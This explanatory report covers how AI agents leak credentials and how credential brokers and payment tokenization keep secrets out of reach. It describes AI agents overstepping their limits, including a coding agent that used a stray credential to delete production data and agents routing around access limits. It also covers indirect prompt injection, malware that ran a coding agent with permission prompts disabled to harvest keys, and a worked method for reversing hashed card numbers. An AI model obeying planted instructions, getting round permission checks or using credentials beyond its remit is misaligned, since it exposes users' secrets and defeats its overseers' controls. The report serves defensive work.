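# Keeping Secrets out of AI Agents' Reach through Tokenization and Credential Brokering

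## AI agents, credentials and how secrets leak

Tokenization and credential brokering let software use a secret without holding it. A secret here is a value that gives power to whoever learns it, such as a password, a card number, or an API key (the string a program sends to an online service to prove that its request is authorised). The payment industry uses tokenization to replace card numbers with substitute values, so most systems that handle a purchase never receive the real number. Credential brokers do something similar for AI agents, which need passwords and keys to carry out tasks for people, and which leak them in ways that ordinary software mostly does not.

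### Agents, context windows and sandboxes

The word "agent" has no settled definition. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory and an environment to act in, such as a browser, file system or database. In a letter answering NIST's request, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, gave a working definition of an agent as an AI system that determines what actions to take and then takes them, through outside tools and services, in pursuit of a user's goals.

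The model only reads and writes text. To act, it writes a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or fetch a page. The scaffolding carries out the request and appends the result to the text the model reads before its next step.

That text is the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as everything a model can refer to while generating a response, and compares it to working memory. It contains the user's messages, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and the web pages it has fetched, and earlier turns stay in place as the conversation grows. This is a problem for secrets, because a key that enters at step three is still in the context at step ninety, along with web pages written by strangers.

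A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent's commands run, usually a container or a small virtual machine with its own file system and restricted network access. Many agents run without one. Docker, which sells sandboxes, points out that a coding agent started on a developer's laptop runs as that developer, with access to the same files and credentials, and has no separate identity with fewer permissions.

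### Why a copied key works

An agent uses an outside service by sending it a request over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives a three-line example. The first line names the resource the agent wants, the second names the server that holds it, and the third, labelled "Authorization", contains the word "Bearer" and a 15-character string. That string is the credential, a secret that proves to the service that the request is authorised. The service checks the string and answers if it is valid. The string is called a bearer credential because anyone who has it can use it in any way its rightful holder can, with no further proof of identity. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* puts API keys in the same class and warns that a key sent with every request is more likely to be exposed or logged.

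Most API keys are bearer credentials because the service only has to compare a string and the developer only has to copy one. The alternative, in which the client proves with each request that it has a cryptographic key without ever sending the key, takes more work to build.

An access token is a credential issued under OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application to act on an account held elsewhere without sharing the password. Access tokens are usually short-lived; the one in Jones and Hardt's sample response expires after 3,600 seconds. Until it expires, a stolen token works as well as a stolen API key. API keys often have no expiry date, and their owners are slow to cancel them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of the credentials the company found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked when it retested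 them in January 2026.

### Where one key ends up

Suppose a developer asks an agent to connect a shop's website to a payment service, and the agent needs the shop's API key.

The developer may simply paste the key into the chat. It is now in the context window, and also on the computers of whichever company runs the model. Dodds (2026), in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents*, notes that vendors sync, log and store transcripts, and that the scanners companies use to find leaked keys look in code and not in a vendor's chat history. (Dodds writes for Kody, a product that keeps keys away from agents.)

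A test published by the security firm Dragos in November 2026 suggests that this is a practical concern. Over five months, the researcher HD Moore sent about two million prompts through widely used AI services, each containing a unique fake secret, such as an access key for an empty Amazon cloud account. Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that each secret went to only one provider, so any attempt to use it would reveal where it had leaked. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that attackers used fake secrets sent to three providers, in some cases despite a setting that asks for zero data retention. The test doesn't establish a leak rate for the industry, but it shows that a pasted key can escape without any mistake by the agent.

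A more careful developer puts the key in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system hands to a program when it starts. Developers often keep these values in a file called `.env` to keep them out of source code. The key then stays out of the context window until something reads the file, which usually happens. Docker describes the common case, in which the agent opens `.env` to find a variable's name and reads its live value too. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the machine's environment variables instead, and leaked working passwords.

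Once the key is in context, or in the hands of a script that the agent runs, it has several ways out:

- **Printed output and logs.** Programmers print values to the screen while hunting for bugs. In an agent, the scaffolding captures whatever a script prints and feeds it to the model. One published add-on for Google Workspace printed its access token in this way, together with the refresh token that obtains new ones.
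- **Error messages.** A failed request often produces a message that quotes the request. If the key was part of the web address, or a password was part of a database's connection string, the message now contains it. Jones and Hardt advise against putting access tokens in web addresses because of the high likelihood that a log will record them. An agent reads its own error messages in order to repair its work, and may copy them into a bug report.
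- **Memory.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes from earlier sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them when a new session starts. A key that finds its way into such notes comes back in sessions that have nothing to do with payments.
- **Generated code.** The agent may write the real value into a configuration file or a test where a dummy belonged, and then commit it, that is, save it to the project's permanent history.

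GitGuardian analysed files that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware campaign had harvested from 6,943 machines and found that each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Most of the machines were automated build servers, not laptops, so the figure describes software development in general more than agents.

Official setup guides for popular tools have made the problem worse by showing users how to type keys straight into configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets on public GitHub in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

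### Prompt injection, and two ways for an agent to go wrong

The leaks described so far can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately through prompt injection, which means planting text that an agent reads and follows as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a line telling AI systems to send the contents of `.env` to a certain address. Security researchers call this form indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent. In direct injection, the attacker controls part of the user's input. According to Anthropic, the user never sees the text planted in an indirect injection, and the agent can't reliably distinguish a tool's legitimate output from instructions hidden inside it.

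Companies, as well as criminals, may plant prompts for AI agents. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been prompting visiting agents to disclose local data and their operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

An agent is compromised when it carries out an outsider's instructions. This usually happens through prompt injection, but malware can also instruct an agent directly. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool with about four million downloads a week. According to Docker, on installation the malware looked for an AI coding agent already on the machine, started it with its permission prompts turned off, and told it to list every file that looked like a key or a wallet. The malware then uploaded the listed files. GitGuardian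 counted 2,349 distinct stolen secrets.

A misaligned agent acts against the wishes of its principals, the people it works for, without any outsider being involved. NIST separates this risk from attacks and describes it as uncompromised models pursuing misaligned objectives. Misalignment ranges from deliberately working towards some other end to taking a route nobody meant to allow. Anthropic's examples are at the milder end. An agent without access to email discovers that it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Another, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters. Both agents stay within their permissions, the operations that a service allows them to perform.

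The two cases call for different defences. A filter that catches planted instructions does not stop a misaligned agent, which acts without them. An outsider often wants to take the key and use it elsewhere, but a misaligned agent can use the key without sending it anywhere. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent came across a stray credential and used it to delete a company's production data.

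### How often secrets leak

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The company sells secret detection and so gains from alarming totals, but it publishes its method. Its software searches each commit for strings that match the known format of a service's keys, and a machine-learning classifier handles passwords and other strings with no fixed format. For the detectors most prone to false alarms, GitGuardian counts a secret only if it judges the first occurrence valid. Public commits grew by about 43% over the same year, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly, and the record total reflects the growth in published code.

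GitGuardian's most often quoted figure is that 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian identified the Claude Code commits by a line naming Claude as co-author, so AI-assisted commits without that line count in the comparison group. From April onward, the Claude Code commits were also about twice as long as the others, which could by itself account for twice as many secrets, and GitGuardian does not give a rate per line. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the tool from that of its users, many of whom were new to programming. GitGuardian stresses that a human decides what to commit.

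The monthly rate for Claude Code commits peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, level with the human baseline. A yearly average of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, can't be higher than the highest month, so the monthly and yearly figures must use different counts. The monthly trend, from roughly double the human rate in the summer to no gap by December, seems more reliable than the 3.2%. It describes 2025, however, and the models have changed several times since.

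The better evidence on agents comes from *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A skill is an add-on that bundles a page of plain-language instructions with scripts for the agent to run. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large skill marketplace, and randomly sampled 17,022 of its 170,226 skills. They narrowed these to 3,156 candidate skills by searching for keywords and then analyzing whether credentials flowed into commands that print, save or transmit them.

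The researchers then ran every candidate skill in a container, using a Claude Code agent supplied with fake credentials. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a prompt injection planted in the material it processed. Of the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously, human reviewers cleared 907 because they sent credentials only to destinations disclosed in their documentation. The remaining 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 by design.

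Those 520 skills contained 1,708 separate faults, 1,371 of them caused by carelessness. In 1,007 of the careless faults, credentials appeared in output, mostly through leftover debugging statements. That is 73.5% of the careless faults and 59% of all faults, far more than any other cause. A forgotten print statement in an ordinary program shows a key to the person running it, but in an agent it puts the key into the context window, where anyone who can question the agent or plant text for it to read can ask for the key.

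The study's methods bias the 3.1% in both directions. The code analysis did not follow a secret once a script had copied it into another variable, so it will have missed leaks. But the study flagged a skill if it leaked even once in three runs under attack, which raises the figure. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked under attack but not consistently in normal use. The figure counts skills, not installations, and comes from one marketplace.

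Chen and colleagues also found keys written directly into the source code of 107 skills. In about 72% of these cases, the commit messages showed signs of AI assistance, but without the same percentage for skills in general, this doesn't show that AI caused the leaks. After developers removed such keys from their repositories, the same keys remained in more than 50 independent copies.

### Why an instruction to keep the secret is not enough

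Writing "never reveal secrets" into the agent's instructions is easy and helps a little. But the instruction is more text in the context window, and the model may instead follow text that an attacker has put there.

Anthropic has published measurements of how often prompt injection succeeds against its models. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Models have improved since then. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best score yet on a prompt injection benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan, though attackers can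 write attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An attack with a 0.1% success rate therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. Real attempts are not independent. If they were, 200 tries at 17.8% each would almost always produce a success, but the actual figure was 78.6%. Repetition still clearly raises the chance of success, and one success is enough because a stolen bearer credential works until someone cancels it.

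Many leaks also happen without the model deciding to reveal anything. The scaffolding captures printed output automatically, and the provider stores the transcript. An agent that has been given a key to use must write it into commands and request headers, so an instruction to "never reveal it" can only mean that the agent should limit where it writes the key. The agent has to judge each case, often without knowing which programs keep logs. A misaligned agent may not follow the instruction.

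Dodds states that a policy the model enforces fails as soon as something causes the model to ignore it. Credential brokers are built to keep keys out of the context window and any file the agent can open, so protecting the keys doesn't depend on such a policy.

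## How the payment industry replaces card numbers with tokens

Shops had to keep card numbers secret from most of their own software long before AI agents existed. A card number is often enough to charge the card, so anyone who copies it can try to spend the customer's money. The shop needs the number only briefly, to collect payment, but without precautions, copies of it end up in the order database, the refund and loyalty systems, and the nightly backups, and a thief can steal it by breaking into any one of them.

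Tokenization reduces the number of systems from which card numbers can be stolen. A protected system keeps the real card number and issues a surrogate value, the payment token, which the shop's other systems store instead. An authorised system can later exchange the token for the card number, a process called de-tokenization. A thief who copies the order database gets only tokens, which should be worthless.

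The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011) describe the parts of a tokenization system and how they work together. Five card companies, including Visa and MasterCard, founded the Council, which also maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), the security rules for businesses that handle card data. The guidelines cover payment tokens that a shop, its bank or its service provider creates after the customer presents a card. A separate standard applies to those defined by EMVCo, the card networks' technical body, according to the Council's *Which types of tokens are addressed by the PCI SSC tokenization documents?*

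### One card number, there and back

Suppose a customer types 4959 0059 0172 3389, one of the guidelines' sample numbers, into a checkout page. Tokenization then takes four steps:

1. The checkout application sends the number to the tokenization system, along with a credential.
2. The tokenization system checks the credential. If the check fails, it refuses the request and logs the attempt.
3. It generates a payment token, or finds the existing one if the card is already on record, and stores the pair in the card data vault.
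4. It returns the payment token, in this example 729129118523184663129, to the checkout application.

The shop can now delete the card number from the checkout application and use the payment token everywhere else.

De-tokenization reverses this process. When a fraud investigator needs the original card number, for example, the investigator's application submits its own credential along with the payment token. The tokenization system checks the credential, searches the vault and returns the card number, or an error if it finds no match. Many shops never need to de-tokenize, and the Council recommends systems that let a shop handle refunds, disputed charges and loyalty points without getting the number back.

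Both exchanges start with a credential, so tokenization still depends on secrets, but it replaces many card numbers scattered over many systems with a few credentials on a few systems. Whoever steals a credential that allows de-tokenization can exchange payment tokens for card numbers, one after another. The Council therefore wants tokenization systems to detect irregular requests and alert staff, and it notes that some systems can slow down or reject such requests.

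The guidelines divide a tokenization system into four parts. Token generation creates the token that replaces the card number, and token mapping links the two. The card data vault stores the linked pairs. Key management handles the cryptographic keys used to encrypt the vault and any used to compute payment tokens.

The PCI Security Standards Council describes the vault, where the card numbers are stored, as often the most attractive target in the system and suggests that it may need more protection than PCI DSS requires. The Council's *Tokenization Product Security Guidelines* (2015) call for encrypting the card numbers in the vault with a key of at least 128 bits of strength and protecting every backup equally well. People who use the system should have to prove their identity in at least two independent ways, and its request logs should not contain full card numbers.

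A shop can run the tokenization system itself or pay a provider to do so. With a provider, the provider is responsible for securing the vault, but the shop still has to protect wherever customers enter their card numbers and any system that can retrieve them.

### Three ways to make a payment token

The simplest method is to assign each card number a random value. The only link between the two is a row in the vault, so an attacker who knows exactly how the software works learns nothing about any card. The 2011 guidelines also allowed sequence numbers and index positions, but in 2015 the Council ruled out using a card's position in a sorted list of card numbers as its payment token, because the order of the payment tokens would reveal the order of the cards.

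A second method computes the payment token by encrypting the card number with a secret key. The system does not have to store the card number, since it can recover the number by decrypting the token with the key. But anyone who steals the key can decrypt every payment token made with it, including future ones.

People have disputed whether the result counts as a token since 2011. In its guidelines that year, the Council acknowledged that such a payment token is an encrypted card number, but left open what this meant for audits. Securosis, a security research firm, considered encryption that preserves a card number's format riskier than tokenization, partly because systems holding the encrypted numbers remain within the scope of the audit. The 2015 guidelines classify encrypted payment tokens separately from ordinary encrypted card numbers, but do not address audits.

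The current rules, version 4.0.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), list index tokens and strong cryptography as separate approved ways to make a stored card number unreadable. They define an index token as a random value from a table. An encrypted card number does not fit that definition, so a shop that encrypts card numbers would be wise to plan for the stricter treatment of encrypted data.

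The third method is a hash, an irreversible function that turns an input into a fixed-length string. The same card number always produces the same hash, so a shop can check a warranty claim from a customer who has lost the receipt by hashing the card they present and comparing the result with the hash on file. This method involves no vault or de-tokenization. However, an attacker who can compute the hashes can also test guesses at the card number.

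Payment tokens also differ in how long they last. A single-use token usually stands for one transaction, while a multi-use token stands for a card, and the system returns the same token each time it receives that card's number. This lets a shop recognise a returning customer or track a card across purchases, but it also lets a thief who steals the records see which purchases were made with the same card.

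In 2011 the Council asked that nobody be able to work out a card number from its payment token, even with access to other pairs of card numbers and tokens. The 2015 guidelines made this a precise test with two hypothetical attackers. The first receives a collection of payment tokens. The second may choose any card numbers and learn their payment tokens, or choose payment tokens and learn their card numbers. Both then guess digits of the card number behind a payment token that neither has seen. The system passes if the second attacker does no better than the first.

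Random assignment passes because each row of the table is independent of the others. A scheme that adds the same secret number to every card number fails, since anyone who has one card number and its token can subtract to find the secret number.

### Reversing a hash with the help of a truncated number

Shops often keep a truncated card number, usually the first six and last four digits, so that staff can ask a customer about "the card ending 3389". Truncation permanently removes the other digits. A truncated number is fairly safe on its own, but it becomes dangerous when the same database also holds a plain hash of the full number.

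An attacker can see that the sample card number starts with 495900 and ends with 3389. Each of the six missing digits has ten possible values, so there are 10<sup>6</sup>, or one million, candidates.

The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which catches most typing errors through a test called the Luhn algorithm. For a 16-digit number, the algorithm doubles every second digit, starting with the first, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all sixteen values. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of 10, and for the sample card it is 70.

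The ten visible digits contribute 52 to that total, so the contribution of the six hidden digits must end in 8. The first five hidden digits can have any values, and for each combination exactly one sixth digit makes the contribution end in 8, which leaves 100,000 candidates. The attacker hashes each candidate and compares the result with the stored hash. The matching candidate has the missing digits 590172.

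CyberCX, a security consultancy, estimates that a 64-core computer can recover about 1,000 card numbers a second this way, or 10 million in under three hours. That requires at most 100 million hashes a second, since each card takes up to 100,000 attempts.

A plain hash is weak even without the truncated number. The first six digits identify the card's issuer and are not secret. Once an attacker guesses them, a billion valid numbers remain, and the same computer could hash them all in well under a minute.

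Adding a salt, a random string that the system mixes into each input before hashing, gives only limited protection. According to Sikich, a firm that advises on these rules, systems generally save the salt unencrypted next to the hash, so a thief who copies the table can include the salt in each guess. The salt prevents the thief from reusing one set of computed hashes for every card, but each card still takes only 100,000 attempts. A secret key gives more protection because an attacker without it cannot compute the hash of even one candidate.

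The Council's rules have moved toward keyed hashing. In its 2011 guidelines, the Council gave the example of a hash with a "strong, secret salt", which amounts to a key if it stays secret. In its 2015 guidelines, it explicitly asked for a secret key. Since 31 March 2025, PCI DSS has required a keyed hash of the entire card number wherever a business relies on hashing to make stored numbers unreadable. The business must treat the key with the same care as an encryption key.

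However, the keyed hashing requirement does not apply to card numbers that a business has already hashed, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Do PCI DSS requirements for keyed cryptographic hashing apply to previously hashed PANs?* (2023). (PAN, for primary account number, is the industry's name for the card number.) Old databases and archives may therefore still contain plain hashes.

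A separate rule requires safeguards to stop anyone from combining hashed and truncated versions of the same number. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How can an entity ensure that hashed and truncated versions cannot be correlated?* (2025), the simplest safeguard is not to keep both. A business that needs both can store them on separate systems with separate access controls, avoid any database link between them, and watch for attempts to match them.

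A payment token can cause a similar problem if it retains some of the card's real digits, because an attacker can combine them with other digits shown in a truncated card number elsewhere. The 2015 guidelines therefore advise against keeping truncated numbers that reveal digits missing from the payment token.

According to the same guidelines, the chance of guessing a card number from its payment token should be below one in a million, but the check digit can raise it to one in 100,000, the same odds as in the worked example above. These odds are tolerable when an attacker can test a guess only by trying to charge the card, because a bank can notice and block repeated failures. But an attacker who has a plain hash of the card number can test all 100,000 candidates without the bank noticing.

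### Encryption and masking

Anyone with the key can read an encrypted card number, so encryption alone generally does not take card data out of a PCI DSS audit. The standard still applies if the encrypted data is in the same environment as the key, or if someone who can reach the data can also reach the key. A storage company that keeps a shop's encrypted backups but cannot decrypt them may be able to exclude them from its own audit.

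Encryption also gives little protection when the system decrypts data automatically. Full-disk encryption protects a stolen disk, but an intruder who has taken over a valid user account on the running machine can read the card numbers. Since 31 March 2025, PCI DSS has not accepted full-disk encryption as the only protection for card numbers on fixed disks.

Masking hides digits on a screen or receipt while the full number remains in storage. PCI DSS allows most staff to see no more than the issuer's prefix and the last four digits. Masking protects the number from someone looking over a clerk's shoulder, but not from someone who copies the database.

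### Which systems the audit covers

Audit scope is the set of systems to which PCI DSS applies. Each system in scope requires work such as security updates, access controls, logging and regular scans, so shops have a financial reason to keep the set small. The core of the scope is the cardholder data environment, which consists of the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data, plus any systems with unrestricted connections to them.

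A tokenization system, including its vault and keys, is always in audit scope. So is anything with access to it, including any system that can exchange a card number for a payment token or the reverse. The checkout application is also in scope because the card number passes through it.

A system that handles only payment tokens may be out. The 2011 guidelines set these conditions:

1. Nobody can feasibly compute the card number from the payment token, from many payment tokens, or from other matching pairs of payment tokens and card numbers.
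2. An attacker who takes over the system and its payment tokens still cannot retrieve the card number.
3. Segmentation isolates the system from every application, system, process and user that can de-tokenize those payment tokens, has access to the tokenization system, vault or keys, or has other information that would reveal the card number.
4. The system has no connection to the tokenization system or its processes, including the vault and key storage.
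5. It is outside the cardholder data environment, has no connection to it, and has no access to credentials that would work on any part of it.
6. It does not store, process or transmit card data, including security codes and PINs, through any other channel.
7. If it handled card data before the shop introduced tokenization, someone has examined it and made sure that every trace is securely deleted.

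These conditions are strict. A sales database that receives payment tokens from an isolated order system can meet them. A refund server that calls the tokenization system directly fails the fourth condition, even if that system never returns a card number. A developer's laptop with the tokenization system's API key in a `.env` file fails the fifth, although it may never have held a card number, and the same condition would apply to an agent's sandbox. Meeting the seventh often requires searching old logs and backups.

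The second condition matters most for the comparison with agents. It covers what an attacker who already controls the system could get from there. The third and fifth conditions cover what else the attacker could reach. A system that can request card numbers is treated much like one that stores them.

The Council describes a system that meets all seven conditions as only "possibly" out of audit scope, and payment tokens that can be used to start a payment may keep it in scope. Tokenization reduces the number of systems to which PCI DSS applies, but it does not exempt the shop from the standard.

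The seven conditions are guidance, and the Council has no programme to certify tokenization products against its 2015 guidelines. The binding test is in PCI DSS version 4.0.1, which puts a system out of audit scope only if it is so well isolated that, even if an attacker compromised it, it could not affect the security of card data. Businesses must confirm their audit scope every year by tracing where card data is stored and sent.

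Version 4.0.1 changed the wording of this test slightly. The earlier text referred to systems that could affect the security of the cardholder data environment, and the new text refers to the security of the data, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes*. The Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* announced that the revision neither added nor removed any requirements. Version 4.0.1 was still the published version when the Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited feedback on it from 3 June to 20 July 2026.

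### Telling a payment token from a card number

To show that a system is out of audit scope, a shop has to show that it contains no card numbers. That is hard if the payment tokens look just like card numbers. These examples come from the 2015 guidelines:

| Card number | Payment token | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 4959 0059 0172 3389 | 729129118523184663129 | The payment token has 21 digits, more than any card number |
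| 3124 005917 23387 | T3245 918234 4251 | The payment token starts with a letter |
| 4959 0059 0172 1234 | 4123 0000 3405 7897 | Not possible by eye: the payment token has 16 digits and passes the Luhn check |

Some payment tokens look like card numbers because old software may reject any other format, and replacing the software can cost more than imitating the format. But these lookalikes make it harder to notice a fault that lets real card numbers pass through the tokenization system unchanged. A simple search of the sales database would reveal the fault if the tokens contained letters. Among lookalikes, the real numbers may go unnoticed on a system that the shop believes is out of audit scope and has therefore not protected as a store of card data.

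The Council therefore asks for a reliable way to tell tokens from card numbers, and wants vendors to share it with the shops that use their products. The 2011 guidelines left the method open and noted that tokens resembling card numbers may require a special tool to identify. The 2015 guidelines name two approaches. The token itself can differ from a card number, for example by having a format that no card uses or opening digits from a reserved range. Alternatively, the system can attach a label to the value, bound to it so that nobody can change the label unnoticed.

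### Security codes and PINs

The 2011 guidelines forbid tokenizing sensitive authentication data, the PCI DSS term for a card's printed security code, its PIN, and the full data from its magnetic stripe or chip. These data help show that the payer has the card or is its rightful owner, and a thief who has them can more easily make counterfeit cards or fraudulent purchases.

The ban follows from a rule that a merchant may not keep sensitive authentication data once the bank has approved or declined the payment, even if the data is encrypted or stored without a card number. A vault that could return a security code later would break this rule, because it would have to keep the code or a means of recovering it. Hashing the code would not help much, since a three-digit code has only 1,000 possible values.

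Version 4.0.1 keeps this prohibition but exempts card issuers and companies that support them if they have a legitimate business need to store the data. Since 31 March 2025, any electronic copy kept before the bank responds must be encrypted. Because of the prohibition, a shop that saves a payment token for a returning customer has no security code to go with it, and must either ask for the code again or charge the card without it.

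## Payment tokens that can be spent, and the fraud that remains

Many payment tokens in a sales database only identify the card a customer used. Others can start a payment, so a thief can spend them without learning the card number. In its 2011 guidelines, the PCI Security Standards Council calls the second kind high-value tokens and warns that they may have "the same value to an attacker" as the card data they replace.

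If a shop charges returning customers by sending its payment provider a payment token and an amount, a thief who copies the tokens and the shop's API key can send the same requests and charge purchases to those customers' cards. The PCI Council asked for extra controls to detect and prevent this fraud but did not describe them. Sue Zloth, a member of the Council's tokenization task force, thought the concern was valid but poorly explained, according to SC Magazine's *PCI Council releases tokenization guidance*.

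The card networks' solution is to restrict where each payment token works, so that a stolen copy is worth little.

### How a network token limits a thief

A network token is a payment token that follows EMVCo's specification. A token service provider, usually the card network, issues it and keeps the link to the real card number. The token passes through the same terminals and banks as a card number, but it works only under conditions set when it is issued. These conditions, called domain restrictions, can limit the token to one phone, one merchant or one way of paying. EMVCo (2024) says these restrictions reduce the value of payment information stolen in a breach.

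Take a customer who adds a card to the wallet app on a phone. EMVCo's *EMV Payment Tokenisation* (2023) sets out the enrolment roughly as follows:

1. The customer enters the card number, and the app sends it to the company that runs the wallet.
2. That company asks the token service provider for a payment token.
3. The token service provider asks the customer's bank to check that the person enrolling the card is its owner.
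4. If the bank approves, the provider issues a token restricted to this phone and to payments in person. The phone stores it, typically in a tamper-resistant chip.

The customer then buys bread for €4 at a bakery:

1. The customer selects the card and holds the phone to the terminal.
2. The phone computes a cryptogram, a short code derived from the details of this purchase and a secret key. It sends the terminal the payment token and the cryptogram, but not the key.
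3. The bakery forwards both through its bank to the card network, with a field stating that the payment was made in person.
4. The token service provider checks the field and the cryptogram, finds the real card number and passes the request to the customer's bank.
5. The bank approves the payment, and the bakery receives the answer without ever seeing the card number.

A thief who breaks into the bakery's systems finds the payment token and a used cryptogram but can't spend money with them. An online shop will reject the token because it works only in person. Loading the token onto another phone doesn't help, because that phone lacks the key needed to compute a new cryptogram. The thief can't reuse the old cryptogram either, since each one is valid for a single transaction.

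How well a payment token protects against fraud depends on the kind of token. Visa (2026) tells British merchants that network tokens are "of no use to any fraudster", which is about right for the bakery's records. But an online shop that keeps a card on file can request a token that works only for that shop, and EMVCo treats the cryptogram as optional for these tokens. Its worked example doesn't use one. Even without a cryptogram, a thief can't use the token at another shop, but one who takes over the first shop's payment system may be able to charge it there. Someone who logs in to the customer's account can also charge it by placing an order.

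An online wallet can use one payment token at many merchants. This spares small shops from having to request tokens themselves, but gives up the restriction to one merchant. In a guest checkout, by contrast, the shop can obtain a token for a single purchase. (Card networks have begun to issue restricted tokens for shopping agents as well.)

A criminal can also exploit the real phone without copying anything from it. In a relay attack, equipment near the phone passes its messages to a distant terminal during the payment. The phone produces a fresh cryptogram, so the one-time check alone may not reveal the fraud. In *Security at network scale* (Fabara, 2026), Visa's chief risk officer mentions demonstrations of relay attacks and argues for several layers of protection around the token.

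### The networks' fraud figures

Visa and Mastercard report much lower fraud on tokenized payments. Both run token services and want merchants to adopt them, and the published figures come from their own data.

In August 2022, Visa reported a 28% reduction in fraud rates from its tokens, based on an analysis covering more than 8,600 card issuers and 800,000 merchants. Fabara puts the reduction for e-commerce at 35%, compared with non-tokenized transactions. A footnote to a 2024 Visa announcement, which FF News reprinted, describes the underlying data as worldwide card-not-present volume for 2023 (payments made without presenting a card to a merchant, mostly online), divided into tokenized and non-tokenized. Visa therefore seems to be comparing two existing groups of payments, not the same payments with and without a token.

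Mastercard (2025) gives figures for the European Union and the United Kingdom, and its comparison includes authentication, a check that the payer is the cardholder:

| Source | Payments studied | Compared with | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, 2022 | Tokenized | Not stated in the announcement's headline figure | 28% lower fraud rate |
| Fabara, 2026 | Tokenized e-commerce | Non-tokenized | 35% lower fraud rate |
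| Mastercard, 2025 | Tokenized or authenticated | Neither | "1.8x" less fraud |
| Mastercard, 2025 | Tokenized and authenticated | Neither | "3x" less fraud |

If "3x less" means a third as much fraud, payments with both protections have 67% less fraud than those with neither, and the 1.8 figure corresponds to 44% less. Glenbrook Partners' *Tokenization and 3-D Secure* (2026), a paper from a payments consultancy, cites 1.8 as the effect of tokenization alone, but Mastercard labels that bar "Tokenized or Authenticated" in its chart. The figure combines payments that had only a token with payments that had only an identity check, so it cannot show how much the token contributed.

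Visa's comparison has a different weakness, which is that the payments merchants tokenize may have been safer even without tokens. A returning customer with a card on file is probably a lower risk than a new customer entering a card number, and merchants that adopt tokens early may also have better fraud teams.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the fraud rate is 0.05% for returning customers and 0.20% for new ones, and tokens make no difference to either. If returning customers account for 80% of tokenized spending and 50% of the rest, the two pools have these fraud rates:

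- Tokenized: 0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 0.20% = 0.08%
- Non-tokenized: 0.5 × 0.05% + 0.5 × 0.20% = 0.125%

The tokenized rate is 36% lower even though the tokens had no effect. Real tokens surely have some effect, since a copied token is harder to spend than a copied card number, but we can't infer its size from a 35% gap between the two pools.

Merchants' routing could also widen the gap. Glenbrook Partners report that many merchants keep the card number as a fallback and some use it to retry a payment after a bank has declined the token. A suspicious payment declined with a token may therefore go through as a non-tokenized transaction. Fraudsters who find tokens difficult may also move to merchants that still accept plain card numbers, which would raise the fraud rate for non-tokenized payments without a matching fall in total fraud.

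Tokenization may also have the opposite effect, protecting payments that do not use tokens by leaving fewer card numbers for thieves to steal. Comparing payments with and without tokens misses that benefit. A trial in which merchants tokenized a random half of otherwise similar payments would solve much of the selection problem but would not capture these wider effects.

### What the French central bank's data add

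France has better public data. Its Observatory for the Security of Payment Means (OSMP) publishes fraud rates by payment method and channel. It doesn't report tokenized payments separately, so mobile payments in shops are the closest proxy for them.

The OSMP's report for 2022, available from Vie publique, put fraud on those mobile payments at 0.061% of their value, six times the rate for all in-person card payments. OSMP's *Annual Report of the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means 2024* (2025) and OSMP's *Rapport annuel de l’Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement 2025* (2026) show what happened next:

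| Year | Fraud per €100,000 of mobile payments in shops | Fraud per €100,000 of all in-person card payments |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €61 | About €10 |
| 2023 | €21 | €11 |
| 2024 | €16 | €11 |
| 2025 | €9 | €11 |

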